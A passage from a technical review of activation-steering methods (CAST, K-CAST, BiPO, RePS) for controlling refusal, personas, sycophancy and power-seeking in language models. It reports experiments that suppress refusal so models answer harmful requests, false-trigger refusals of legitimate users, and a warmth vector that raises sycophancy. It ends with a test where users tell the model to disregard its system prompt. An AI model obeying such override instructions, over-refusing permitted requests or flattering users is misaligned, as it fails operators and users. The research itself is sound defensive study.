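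However, the test measures performance in distribution, because the training and test prompts come from the same sources. Mixtral wrote the harmful training prompts as variations on Sorry-Bench questions, and the harmless prompts in both sets come from Alpaca. The harmful and harmless prompts also differ in more than harmfulness. A typical harmful training prompt asks for a derogatory term for a woman, while a typical harmless one asks for two questions about computer networking. A gate could separate these by their emotional tone or by whether the subject is a person. Harmless requests that sound harmful, such as a nurse's question about lethal doses, would be a harder test.

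Lee and colleagues also counted refusals generously. They counted an answer as a refusal if a trained classifier labelled it as one or if it contained any expression from a list that included "sorry" but also "violence", "illegal" and "harm". A model that wrote a violent story on request could therefore be counted as refusing. This affects all the columns, so the differences between them are more trustworthy than the absolute numbers.

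The gate's performance levelled off quickly as the number of training examples grew, which Lee and colleagues attribute to CAST's reliance on distinctions the model already represents. This suggests that the choice of examples matters more than their number.

### Combined and flipped conditions

A rule can combine several condition vectors. For example, the rule "if the prompt is hate speech or asks for a legal opinion, refuse" checks two similarities, each at its own best layer, and steers the model toward refusal if either condition is met. A rule can also subtract the behavior vector to suppress refusal in a chosen category.

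To test such rules, Lee and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite 1,300 Alpaca prompts to involve sexual content, legal opinions, hate speech, crime planning or health advice. The rewrites kept each original's first word, approximate length and sentence structure. For example, a request for three adjectives that describe a day became a request for three aspects of copyright law. This test is better controlled than the harmfulness test because the gate can't use the format to tell the categories apart. Lee and colleagues used 700 prompts per category for training and 500 for testing, and set each category against the other five, including the unaltered prompts.

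Conditional steering could add refusal to single categories of request, or combinations of them, while the model still answered ordinary requests. Rules that removed refusal in one category and added it in another were less effective, because the two changes could conflict. Each added condition also adds false triggers. If five independent conditions each trigger wrongly on 2% of ordinary prompts, a rule that steers when any of them triggers will wrongly steer on 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%, of those prompts.

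Reversing the comparison makes CAST steer on exactly the prompts it would otherwise leave alone. With a condition vector for health, for example, the model then answers health questions and refuses everything else. The developer doesn't have to list the topics to refuse. In tests, the restriction also worked on four categories absent from the training data, including gambling and malware.

Restricting a model to one topic worked better when the topic was semantically far from the others. It worked better for hate speech, for example, than for legal opinions. Lee and colleagues measured this distance with a separate sentence-embedding model and found that it correlated with the rise in refusals outside the allowed topic. The weaker results for closely related topics are a drawback for specialised assistants, since a health assistant receives many questions about related topics such as insurance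 or diet. In most categories, CAST still outperformed a plain instruction to answer only one kind of request.

Reversing the rule also reverses the effect of a missed detection, which now causes a refusal instead of preventing one. If the gate recognizes 90% of health questions, the model refuses the other 10%, which come from the people the assistant is meant to serve.

### Errors of the gate and errors of the vector

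A conditional method can fail because the gate misses a prompt it should steer or triggers on one it should leave alone. It can also fail when the gate is right but the vector doesn't produce the behavior. Better thresholds can reduce only the gate errors. CAST doesn't change the vector, so steering still shifts the model's behavior in the wrong direction on anti-steerable inputs that pass the gate.

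The results of Lee and colleagues let us estimate failures of the gate and of the vector separately. When the vector is always on, there is no gate, so any harmful request the model still answers is a failure of the vector. This happened for 22.9% of harmful prompts in Danube 3 Chat, a 4-billion-parameter model, but for only 2% in Hermes 2 Pro and none in the small Qwen model. Even with a perfect gate, Danube would therefore still answer more than a fifth of harmful requests.

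If the gate catches a share r of the harmful prompts, and if caught and missed prompts are otherwise alike, the three refusal rates should satisfy

gated = r · (always on) + (1 − r) · unsteered

Solving for r gives (83.3 − 19.3) / (98.0 − 19.3), or about 81%, for Hermes 2 Pro and 83% for the small Qwen model. The estimate is between 76% and 83% for all the models except the larger Qwen, so the gates missed roughly a fifth of the harmful prompts. The final refusal rates are higher than r only because the models refused some of the missed prompts without steering. The same calculation for harmless prompts gives false-trigger rates between 0.3% and 7%.

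The larger Qwen model doesn't fit this formula, because it refused more harmful prompts with the gate (86.7%) than with the vector always on (84.4%). The two setups differ only on prompts that the gate doesn't steer. So unless randomness in the model's answers explains the difference, the gate must have missed at least ten harmful prompts that the model refused by itself but answered when steered toward refusal.

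The share of steering-induced refusals that are wrong depends heavily on how rare the targets are. Suppose a service receives 10,000 prompts and 1% of them are targets. If the gate catches 90% of the targets and steering works on 95% of those, the model correctly refuses about 86 prompts. If the gate also triggers on 2% of the 9,900 other prompts, and steering makes the model refuse all of them, there are 198 wrong refusals, or about 70% of the total. In a test with 450 targets and 500 other prompts, the same system would produce about 385 correct refusals and 10 wrong ones.

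A better vector would hardly help in this example. If steering worked on every caught prompt, correct refusals would rise from 86 to 90, but there would still be 198 wrong ones. A stricter threshold would help far more. If it caught only 70% of the targets but triggered on 0.2% of the other prompts, there would be about 67 correct refusals and 20 wrong ones.

CAST's grid search would still select the looser threshold, because it calculates F1 on equal numbers of target and other prompts. There, the looser threshold has an F1 of 0.94 and the stricter one 0.82. When only 1% of prompts are targets, the looser threshold drops to 0.46 and the stricter one to 0.74. CAST users should therefore choose the threshold on a mix of prompts that resembles real traffic, or weight the two kinds of error by how serious each is.

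### Tests by other researchers

*SteeringSafety*, a benchmark that Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) first posted in 2025, contains the broadest outside test of CAST-style gating. They tested five steering methods on three small instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They used each method to steer refusal, hallucination or bias, then measured the effect on that behavior and on everything else covered by 18 datasets, including sycophancy, reasoning, moral judgment and political views.

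They report two numbers. Effectiveness is the share of the possible improvement that steering achieves, so raising a score from 0.60 to 0.70 counts as 0.25. Side effects, which they call entanglement, are the root mean square of the changes on all the datasets outside the steered category:

entanglement = √(mean of (steered score − unsteered score)²)

Squaring prevents a gain on one dataset from cancelling a loss on another.

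They compared three settings. The standard setting discards any combination of layer and coefficient that shifts the model's predictions on Alpaca prompts by a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of more than 0.1, where zero means identical predictions. The unfiltered setting keeps whichever combination steers best. The conditional setting also has no filter, but uses a CAST-style gate to decide whether to steer on each prompt.

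For refusal, steering without the filter was more effective than the standard setting, but its side effects were often more than twice as large. Gated steering was about as effective as unfiltered steering, with side effects close to those of the standard setting. For hallucination, gated steering was usually the most effective of the three and had only slightly larger side effects.

Gating did worse on bias. Siu and colleagues attribute this to the gate triggering too often, because the bias questions resembled the Alpaca prompts used to calibrate it. So the gate's errors depend on how distinct the target prompts are, as in the experiments that restricted a model to one topic.

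Gating also left some side effects in place. When Siu and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B to contradict its source text less often, the gated model began complying with some harmful requests, agreed with more biased statements and scored worse on moral questions. Gated steering against bias sharply lowered accuracy on questions about contradictory texts. These side effects come from prompts in other categories that triggered the gate, because a gate that triggered only on the intended category would leave answers on every other dataset unchanged and entanglement would be zero. Entanglement doesn't cover side effects on the target prompts themselves, which no gate could prevent.

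In these experiments, Siu and colleagues suppressed refusal so that the model would answer harmful requests, whereas Lee and colleagues induced it. Siu and colleagues didn't test inducing refusal because constant steering toward refusal makes a model refuse everything and because the unsteered models already complied with fewer than 5% of the harmful prompts. Their results support the idea of gating but don't replicate CAST's main result.

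A second outside test is less favorable. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, used CAST as a baseline for their own method, which alters the model's attention. They steered Llama-3.1-8B toward power-seeking, wealth-seeking, corrigibility and truthfulness, and then gave it unrelated tasks. The table shows part of their results. The power-seeking score is a judge model's rating from 1 to 4, and the other three columns are percentages:

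| Method | Power-seeking | Truthful and informative answers | Grade-school math | Science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.83 | 46.1 | 75.2 | 66.3 |
| CAA, always on | 2.49 | 76.8 | 14.0 | 25.0 |
| CAST | 2.04 | 58.2 | 41.8 | 40.5 |

CAST did less damage than CAA, but accuracy on math problems still fell by 33 points, and its steering effect was much weaker. If both methods did equal damage to each problem they steered, CAST's gate would have triggered on about 55% of the math problems. This estimate is rough because the methods may have used different strengths. Luo and colleagues also chose each method's strength to maximize the steering effect, without regard to side effects, and they had less reason to tune a baseline carefully.

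The behavior being steered probably matters too. Harmful requests form a recognizable category, but power-seeking can appear in the answer to almost any open-ended question, so a gate that uses only the prompt has no clear category to detect.

### Making false triggers less costly

Instead of preventing false triggers, developers can train the model so that steering does little harm on ordinary prompts. Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Without Side Effects*, proposed this three months before CAST. Their method, KL-then-steer, adds randomly chosen steering vectors while the model processes ordinary questions and trains it to make the same predictions as the original, unsteered model. The training minimizes the average of

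KL(steered model's predictions ‖ original model's predictions)

over prompts and vectors. Afterwards, the developer steers the retrained model in the usual way.

Steering still worked on jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety training, even though this training could have made the model ignore steering altogether. Stickland and colleagues' explanation is that the training data contained no jailbreaks. With their best version of Llama-2-7B-Chat, 44% fewer jailbreaks succeeded than with the original, and the score on MT-Bench, a test of conversational quality, fell by only 1.5%. However, the method changes the model's weights, and avoiding that is one of the main attractions of steering.

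Stickland and colleagues also tried a gate, a logistic classifier on the activations. Classifiers in the lower layers performed poorly. The team chose layer 20 of 32 because it was the lowest at which the classifier recognized ordinary MT-Bench prompts as safe with an accuracy clearly above chance (more than 60%). These prompts came from a different source than the classifier's training data. Its weak performance on new harmless prompts is a reason to reduce the harm false triggers do, as well as their number.

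### Choosing the sign of the vector

Some vectors help one group of inputs and hurt another, so a gate that only turns steering on or off cannot make full use of them. K-CAST, a variant of CAST, adds or subtracts the vector depending on the input. Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*.

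They studied a reasoning error in which a model judges an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether it follows. They generated about 16,000 short arguments, each valid or invalid and plausible or absurd, and the model had to answer "valid" or "invalid". One valid argument could conclude, for example, that some apples are institutions. Steering with a difference-in-means vector, computed from the model's correct and incorrect answers, improved the balance between accuracy and this bias in six of eight models. In the other two, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 3B, no fixed coefficient did better than no steering.

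The reason was that positive coefficients raised accuracy on invalid arguments and negative ones raised it on valid arguments. The vector mostly pushed the model toward one of the two answers. This resembles the answer-format bias that Tan and colleagues found.

K-CAST stores the activation of every training argument along with its label, +1 for valid and −1 for invalid. For a new argument, it finds the k stored activations with the highest cosine similarity and takes the majority label ŷ. It then steers with

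h′ = h − ŷ · α · v

so that it subtracts the vector for arguments it classifies as valid and adds it for the others. Valentino and colleagues compared this with a version of CAST that has one condition vector for valid arguments and one for invalid ones, and follows whichever is more similar. The content effect in the table is the average gap in accuracy between plausible and absurd arguments and between valid and invalid ones, so lower is better:

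| Model and method | Accuracy | Content effect |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, unsteered | 77.8% | 17.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, CAST | 81.0% | 15.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, K-CAST | 92.6% | 4.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, unsteered | 85.3% | 7.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, CAST | 85.9% | 4.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, K-CAST | 85.3% | 5.2 |

The gain in Llama is large, evidently because averaging all valid arguments into one condition vector discarded information that the individual examples retained. In Qwen, accuracy hardly changed, and the simpler gate reduced the content effect slightly more.

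However, the gate classifies arguments as valid or invalid, which is the same task the model is tested on. Once the classifier has assigned a label, the vector only steers the model towards outputting it. The accuracy of the nearest-neighbour classifier alone would be a useful baseline. The result shows that the model's activations contain the correct answer more often than its output does. It is weaker evidence that choosing a sign would help with sycophancy or tone, where someone would first have to find out which inputs need which sign.

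It is also uncertain how well K-CAST transfers, because Valentino and colleagues tested side effects and new reasoning tasks with fixed coefficients in three other models. In those tests, steering raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, by 2% to 12%. It also lowered Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on a new deduction task from 62.2% to 52.2%.

### Predicting whether steering will succeed

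The gates in CAST and K-CAST classify the prompt. Another kind of classifier predicts whether steering will work on that prompt, which addresses the problem of uneven effects more directly. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, built one from 1.4 million steered answers. They steered three models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters on 50 Alpaca prompts, using 150 concepts that ranged from using emojis to taking on the persona of a caring friend. They tested difference-in-means vectors at 45 strengths and vectors from a linear classifier at 18.

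A judge model sorted the answers into three groups. Under-steered answers lack the concept, over-steered answers no longer address the prompt coherently, and successful answers express the concept while still addressing the prompt coherently. Human annotators mostly agreed with the judge. Averaged over all strengths, only 11% to 23% of the answers were successful, depending on the model and the kind of vector. As strength increased, answers went from under-steered to successful to over-steered, but the range of strengths that worked varied widely between concepts and less so between prompts.

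The predictor, SteerBoost, works in four steps:

1. The steered model writes the first six tokens of its answer.
2. The unsteered model processes the same prompt and the same six tokens, so any difference in activations comes from steering.
3. SteerBoost compares the two sets of activations at several layers and tokens. It measures, for example, how far steering has moved the activation and how closely the movement follows the steering vector.
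4. A set of decision trees, trained on the labelled answers, predicts one of the three outcomes.

Fan and colleagues report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three outcomes. For difference-in-means vectors, it was about 0.80 on new combinations of prompts and familiar concepts, and about 0.72 on 30 concepts left out of the training data. For vectors from a linear classifier, it was 0.68 to 0.74 on the new combinations and 0.65 to 0.69 on the left-out concepts. The most useful signals came from the first two tokens and described the direction of the movement more than its size.

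Successful steering was the hardest outcome for the predictor to recognize. It found 87% to 93% of the over-steered answers, but labelled 20% to 37% of the successful ones as under-steered. If used to decide when to steer, it would therefore block many attempts that would have worked, so it is better at preventing incoherent text than at finding inputs on which steering succeeds.

Fan and colleagues used SteerBoost to search for a suitable strength for each prompt. SteerBoost ranked the strengths by their predicted chance of success, and the model wrote full answers at the top-ranked strengths until a judge accepted an answer. With up to 20 attempts per prompt, this search reached about 98% of the success rate of trying every strength, while generating about 11% as many tokens. It still needs a judge to recognize a good answer, and it cannot help with prompts for which no strength works.

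Side effects may also be predictable. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured how steering three open models changed other behaviors in a set of 67. They predicted the direction of these changes from the unsteered activations much more accurately than simple baselines did.

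## Vectors trained on preference pairs: BiPO and RePS

A gate can prevent a vector from being applied to the wrong prompts, but it can't improve the vector. Other researchers still use the simplest form of steering, adding one vector to every input, but they train that vector by gradient descent on pairs of complete answers to the same question. One answer in each pair shows the behavior and the other doesn't.

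Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) motivated this approach in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* with a criticism of CAA. CAA takes its activations at the letter of a multiple-choice answer, which assumes that the model would go on to show the behavior after that letter. Cao and colleagues tested this by letting the model continue. One wealth-seeking question describes gold buried nearby and asks whether to claim it in secret (A) or notify the authorities (B). They appended (A) to the question, added CAA's wealth-seeking vector, and had Llama-2-7B-Chat continue the text. It replied that it could not recommend claiming the wealth without telling anyone.

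They often saw such contradictions, especially when the appended option was unethical. In these cases, the activation at the option's letter is taken just before the model contradicts that option, so a vector computed from such activations may not change what the model writes.

### Direct preference optimization and the BiPO loss

Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method from 2023, fine-tunes a chat model on pairs of answers that people have ranked. Older methods first train a reward model to predict the rankings, then use reinforcement learning to increase the predicted reward. DPO needs no reward model. Its loss raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, both relative to a frozen copy of the original model, called the reference model. A setting β controls how far the trained model may drift from the reference.

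Cao and colleagues apply this loss to a steering vector and call the method bi-directional preference optimization (BiPO). They freeze the model's weights, so training changes only the vector v, and the unsteered model serves as the reference. Let p(r | q, v) be the probability that the model answers question q with r when v is added at the chosen layer. Steering changes the log-probability of the answer by

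gain(r) = log p(r | q, v) − log p(r | q, 0)

and shifts the model's preference between the target answer r⁺ and the opposite answer r⁻ by

G(v) = gain(r⁺) − gain(r⁻)

For a single pair, the loss is

loss = −log σ(β · G(v)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training starts from v = 0, where G is zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. Suppose v then raises the log-probability of the target answer by 4 and lowers that of the opposite answer by 6. G is now 10, and the loss falls to 0.31 with β = 0.1, the value Cao and colleagues use. At G = 50 the loss is 0.007, and increasing G further for that pair hardly reduces it.

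A difference-in-means vector weights every pair equally. In BiPO, a pair's influence on the next update is proportional to 1 − σ(β · G), so a pair with G = −10 counts 2.7 times as much as one with G = +10. Training therefore gives more weight to the pairs that the vector currently moves the wrong way, which correspond to anti-steerable inputs in the training set. This helps only if a single vector can move all the pairs in the right direction.

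The full loss also contains a random sign d, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability at each training step:

loss = −log σ(d · β · G(d · v))

When d is +1, this is the loss above. When d is −1, the model runs with −v added, and the loss falls if the opposite answer becomes more probable. This trains the same vector to strengthen the behavior when added and weaken it when subtracted.

BiPO trains almost directly for steerability, which Tan and colleagues measure as a slope. With coefficients of −1, 0 and +1, that slope is (G(v) − G(−v)) / 2, except that BiPO measures G on whole answers and they use single letters. At each training step, BiPO picks a sign at random and either raises G(v) or lowers G(−v). For a short vector these two goals are nearly the same, because the model responds almost linearly and G(−v) is close to −G(v). The random sign matters only when the vector is long enough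 for its effects in the two directions to differ in size.

### Tests on personas, facts and general knowledge

Cao and colleagues tested BiPO on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct. They trained most vectors on 300 to 700 pairs and used the layers where CAA works best in each model. Their main test covered four personas from the same collection of model-written questions that Tan and colleagues drew on. The models answered open-ended questions, and GPT-4 rated how strongly each answer showed the behavior, from 1 to 4. These are average ratings for three of the personas in Llama:

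| Persona | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 1.20 | 1.67 | 2.38 |
| Wealth-seeking | 1.25 | 1.46 | 1.89 |
| Willing to become less helpful, honest and harmless | 1.30 | 1.50 | 1.62 |

In both models, BiPO moved the ratings over a wider range than either CAA or a variant of CAA that uses free-form answers. The size of the effect still depended heavily on the behavior. Adding the vector raised the rating for power-seeking by 0.71 but the rating for the last behavior by only 0.12.

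Each number is an average over 200 test questions, or 82 for the last persona. Cao and colleagues don't report how many questions had ratings that moved the wrong way. BiPO's loss should make such cases less common on the training pairs, but these tests don't show whether it does so on new questions.

They also trained a vector on 327 questions from TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test about common misconceptions, and tested it on 409 others. The trained vector improved accuracy substantially in both models, while the two untrained vectors had little effect. Trained refusal vectors also had a much larger effect than the untrained ones on how often Llama complied with harmful requests.

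Side effects on general knowledge were too small to detect. Llama answered 45.9% of 1,710 MMLU questions correctly without steering and between 45.4% and 46.0% with one of the persona vectors added or subtracted. Mistral scored 57.3% without steering and between 56.1% and 58.5% with it. The sampling error for a test of this size is about 1.2 percentage points. However, MMLU answers are single letters, so the test can't detect damage that builds up over a long response.

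Cao and colleagues also tested combinations of vectors. Adding the power-seeking and wealth-seeking vectors together raised the power-seeking rating to 2.67, higher than with the power-seeking vector alone. Adding the hallucination vector raised the rating for the third persona in the table from 1.62 to 1.94. They call this synergy and present it as an advantage, but it also means that a vector trained for one behavior can have side effects on another.

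The vectors transferred well between related models. Those trained on Llama-2-7B-Chat also steered Vicuna-7B, a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned on user conversations, and another version fine-tuned on Chinese instructions. Cao and colleagues translated the test questions for the Chinese model, so the vectors worked in a language that was not in their training data. Cao and colleagues did not test prompts that argue against the behavior, where Tan and colleagues found that fixed vectors lose strength.

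### How AxBench scores a vector

The persona tests cover a handful of behaviors and rate only how strongly an answer shows each one. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is much broader, covering 500 concepts for each of four combinations of model and layer. The concepts come from automatically generated descriptions of patterns in the activations of Gemma 2 models. Typical ones are "terms related to online gambling and casinos" and "terms related to biochemical compounds and their effects".

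For each concept, another language model writes 72 answers that work it into responses to ordinary instructions, and the model to be steered supplies 72 ordinary answers. Each method computes or trains its vector from these examples. The steered model then answers 10 new instructions at each of 14 strengths. A judge model rates every answer on the concept, the instruction and fluency, with 0, 1 or 2 points on each scale. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

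score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer with 2, 2 and 1 points scores 1.5. An answer with a zero on any scale scores 0, so a vector that forces the concept into gibberish gets no credit. The benchmark uses five of the ten instructions to choose the best strength for each concept and reports the average score on the other five. The strength is therefore not chosen on the test answers, but it is still set separately for each vector.

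AxBench also tests whether a direction can recognize text that contains a concept, and this ability turns out to be quite separate from steering. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, difference-in-means vectors recognized concepts almost perfectly, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.955 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance), but their steering score was only 0.322. Directions from a trained linear classifier recognized concepts nearly as well (0.933) but steered even worse (0.108). Training a vector to tell two kinds of activations apart therefore does not ensure that it will change the text much.

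### How RePS changes the loss

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, designed a preference loss for this benchmark, reference-free preference steering (RePS). They extended the AxBench data so that each of the 72 instructions has both an ordinary answer r⁻ and an answer r⁺ that contains the target concept. For example, one instruction asks what a fixed asset is in finance. The ordinary answer defines the term, while the answer for the biochemistry concept compares fixed assets to enzymes and proteins.

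With |r| as the number of tokens in an answer, the part of the loss that trains the vector to add a concept is

S = (w / |r⁺|) · log p(r⁺ | q, αv) − (1 / |r⁻|) · log p(r⁻ | q, αv)

loss = −log σ(S)

Unlike BiPO, RePS doesn't subtract the log-probabilities of the unsteered model. The original model still influences training through the weight

w = max(1, log p(r⁻ | q, 0) − log p(r⁺ | q, 0))

which grows as the concept answer becomes less probable without steering. BiPO measures progress from the original model's starting point, whereas RePS pushes harder the more the original model resists.

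The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so a longer answer can contribute a larger difference. Dividing by the number of tokens prevents long answers from dominating. Lee, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026) ran into this length problem in *Letting Tutor Personas Speak Up for LLMs*, where they used a loss modeled on BiPO to imitate the styles of 21 human math tutors. At full strength, the steered model's replies were too long, and they had to reduce the coefficient at test time. Their vector raised the average similarity between the model's replies and the real tutor's from 0.385 to 0.426 in the middle of a conversation, but lowered it from 0.392 to 0.321 in the opening turns, probably because greetings leave little room for a personal style.

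RePS also varies the steering coefficient α during training. For Gemma 2, each training step uses one of ten values between 2 and 20, so the vector has to work across a range of strengths. Wu, Yu and colleagues found that this made the results depend much less on settings such as the learning rate.

The last change concerns suppression. BiPO trains −v to produce the opposite behavior, but the opposite of mentioning casinos is simply an ordinary answer. RePS instead removes the concept's direction from the activation if it is present:

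h′ = h − (max(0, h · v) / |v|²) · v

The edit removes only as much of the direction v as the activation contains, so it depends on the input. With v = (2, 0), an activation of (3, 4) becomes (0, 4), while (−3, 4) is unchanged. A second loss term, with the two answers swapped, trains the model to prefer the ordinary answer after this removal. When Wu, Yu and colleagues later tested suppression, however, they went back to subtracting a fixed multiple of v.

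### Scores on AxBench

Wu, Yu and colleagues compared RePS with BiPO and with the ordinary language-modeling loss, which only raises the probability of the concept answer. They gave the language-modeling loss the same varied coefficients as RePS. The table adds the difference-in-means scores from Wu, Arora and colleagues, and the scores for prompting, where another language model writes an instruction to include the concept:

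| Method | Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | 0.297 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| BiPO | 0.199 | 0.217 | 0.179 |
| Language-modeling loss | 0.663 | 0.788 | 0.580 |
| RePS | 0.756 | 0.892 | 0.624 |
| Prompting | 0.698 | 1.075 | 1.072 |

At layer 20 of the larger model, RePS scored almost three times as high as difference-in-means. Part of that gap may come from the data. RePS was trained on matched pairs, while the difference-in-means vectors were computed from answers to different instructions, so the subtraction cancels less unrelated content than it does in CAA. Prompting scored higher than every vector in the larger model. In the smaller model, RePS scored higher than prompting at layer 10 but not at layer 20.

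The ordinary language-modeling loss achieves most of the improvement over BiPO without preference pairs. The RePS formula suggests why this loss and RePS perform similarly. Suppose both answers have 100 tokens, with log-probabilities of −50 for the ordinary answer and −250 for the concept answer. Then w is 200 and S starts at about −500. For values this negative, −log σ(S) is almost exactly −S, so the RePS loss amounts to a heavily weighted language-modeling loss on the concept answer plus a slight push against the ordinary one. Consistent with this, Wu, Yu and colleagues found that the two losses produce vectors with similar directions.

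The advantage of RePS also shrinks in larger models. On 100 concepts, it scored 1.230 in Gemma-3-12B and 1.269 in Gemma-3-27B, against 1.219 and 1.228 for the language-modeling loss. Wu, Yu and colleagues saw differences of up to 0.05 between repeated runs, which is more than either gap. Prompting scored higher than both methods, at 1.486 and 1.547.

AxBench doesn't report how evenly steering works across prompts, but its scoring rule gives a range for the share of answers that scored zero. Because each scale allows only 0, 1 or 2 points, an answer scores either 0 or at least 1. An average of 0.892 therefore means that between 11% and 55% of the RePS answers scored zero, because they lacked the concept, ignored the instruction or were not fluent. For difference-in-means, with an average of 0.322, the share was between 68% and 84%. So RePS fails on fewer prompts than the untrained vector,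 even though it too adds a single fixed vector to every prompt. These scores can't identify anti-steerable inputs. If the concept is casinos, an answer that never mentions them gets a zero whether steering had no effect or the opposite of the intended effect.

Adding a gate gave negligible gains on the remaining failures. Wu, Yu and colleagues trained versions that set a separate coefficient for each token, and others that steer only when a classifier rates the concept as too weak.

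### Why BiPO does well in one test and poorly in the other

BiPO clearly beat CAA in its own paper, but on AxBench it scored below difference-in-means in two of the three columns above. Wu, Yu and colleagues attribute this to the reference model. They argue that BiPO keeps the steered model close to the original, which assigns an extremely low probability to a casino metaphor in an answer about finance.

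The loss function shows how this could happen. In the finance question, suppose steering changes the log-probability of the ordinary answer from −50 to −70 and that of the concept answer from −250 to −220. G is then 50 and BiPO's loss is close to zero, but the concept answer is still e^150 times less probable than the ordinary one. In a persona question, a chat model might plausibly write either answer. If the target answer starts at −110 and the opposite one at −100, the same shift of 50 makes the target answer more probable than the opposite one.

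This can't be the whole explanation, though. The test used coefficients of up to 10 for BiPO vectors, which could have made up for a vector that was merely too short. A smaller β would also have required a larger shift before the loss leveled off, but Wu, Yu and colleagues kept β at 0.1.

The training settings are another likely cause. BiPO used a training coefficient of 1, as in the original method, while its competitors used values from 2 to 20. This difference can have a large effect. Wu, Arora and colleagues had earlier trained vectors with the language-modeling loss and a coefficient of 1, and these scored 0.024 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. The same loss scored 0.788 with varied coefficients and newly tuned settings. For BiPO on the Gemma 2 models, Wu, Yu and colleagues also tried learning rates of 0.04 and 0.08, at least 80 times the rate Cao and colleagues had used, and trained each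 vector on only 72 pairs. They say they chose BiPO's coefficients to get the best performance from it. But without a version of BiPO that shares RePS's other settings, we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the reference model.

### BiPO in larger models

Wu, Yu and colleagues also cite a negative result from Google DeepMind as evidence that BiPO works less well in production-sized models. In 2025, Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja reported trying to make Gemini more truthful with BiPO vectors. In the first version of Gemini 1.5, the vectors raised TruthfulQA scores by more than 10% while mostly preserving the model's other abilities. After an update to the model, the vectors no longer beat prompting, and the team ended the project.

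The details support the narrower conclusion that, on multiple-choice questions, prompting had improved and the vector had not become weaker. On the updated model, a vector trained on 256 questions still raised accuracy from 75% to 92.6%. Putting the same 256 questions and answers into the prompt gave 95%, whereas in the older model it had raised accuracy only from 74.6% to 78.8%. For free-form answers, a judge had slightly preferred the steered ones in the older model, but steering made them slightly worse in the updated model.

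The vectors also seemed to improve Gemini's ability to spot invented answers in a second dataset, but the team later discovered that the dataset's labels were reversed. Turner and Kurzeja doubt that TruthfulQA measures truthfulness at all, so a vector may have learned only to exploit patterns in its questions.

The team also found that plain DPO, without the random sign, trained vectors that performed about as well as BiPO's, as one would expect if the model responds almost linearly to vectors of this length. Results from very small training sets were unstable. In the older model, one update on a single question could raise accuracy by more than 10 points, but in the newer model a single question gave no significant gain. There is little other evidence on how much BiPO vectors depend on their training examples.

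Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) got a more favorable result in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, using BiPO to control how warm and personal Llama-3.1-70B was in conversation. They needed a treatment with adjustable doses for two trials with a total of 3,534 people, some of whom talked to the model every weekday for a month. They trained on 15,896 examples, including longer conversations, and compared 32 candidate vectors from different layers, training lengths and model sizes.

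In a pilot study, 297 people rated conversations at several coefficients. Their ratings of warmth and sociability rose steadily with the coefficient, and the text stayed coherent. The vector gave finer control than prompts did. Each unit of the coefficient raised an automated rating on a ten-point scale by 2.39 points, while equivalent steps in the instructions raised it by 1.83 points in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.78 in GPT-4o. When a simulated user asked the model to change its style, the steered model's rating shifted by less than 0.25 points, while the prompted models' ratings dropped by about 4. This test used coefficients of ±1.5, but the trials used at most ±1.

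Kirk and colleagues also measured side effects. On most of 12 benchmarks, performance stayed within 2% to 5% of the unsteered model for coefficients between −1 and 1. But the rate of sycophantic answers rose from 36.9% at −1.5 to 88.6% at +1.5. Warmth and flattery may be hard to separate in any training data, and nothing in a preference loss separates them if the preferred answers contain both.

This success suggests that something other than model size limits BiPO. A chat model can plausibly answer in either a warm or a formal tone, so the two answers in each pair start out much closer in probability than those in an AxBench pair. The vector also had over 200 times as much training data.

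### When users tell the model to ignore its instructions

The resistance to users' requests that Kirk and colleagues observed also appears with RePS. A developer who wants to keep a behavior out of a model's answers can forbid it in the system prompt or subtract a steering vector. Wu, Yu and colleagues compared the two on AxBench concepts, with test instructions rewritten to provoke the concept. They scored the answers as before, except that they subtracted the concept score from 2 and used the result in its place. Prompting scored higher than RePS in every model, for example 1.258 against 1.031 in Gemma-3-27B.

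The order reversed when users argued back. For this test, Wu, Yu and colleagues used 20 simple rules, such as including at least four hashtags or replying with emojis, and tried to stop the model from following them. The user's message then told the model to disregard its system prompt. They placed the system prompt either before or after this message. The table shows suppression scores without and with the attack:

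| Method | Gemma-2-9B, no attack | Gemma-2-9B, attack | Gemma-3-27B, no attack | Gemma-3-27B, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt before the message | 0.924 | 0.561 | 0.774 | 0.275 |
| System prompt after the message | 1.220 | 0.320 | 0.815 | 0.135 |
| Language-modeling vector | 1.198 | 0.873 | 0.969 | 0.700 |
| RePS vector | 1.124 | 0.952 | 0.960 | 0.734 |

In Gemma-3-27B, the attack cut the system prompt's score by about two thirds or more, but the RePS vector's by only a quarter. Larger models follow instructions better, so they are also more likely to follow a user's instruction to ignore earlier ones. The vector doesn't depend on the model following instructions.

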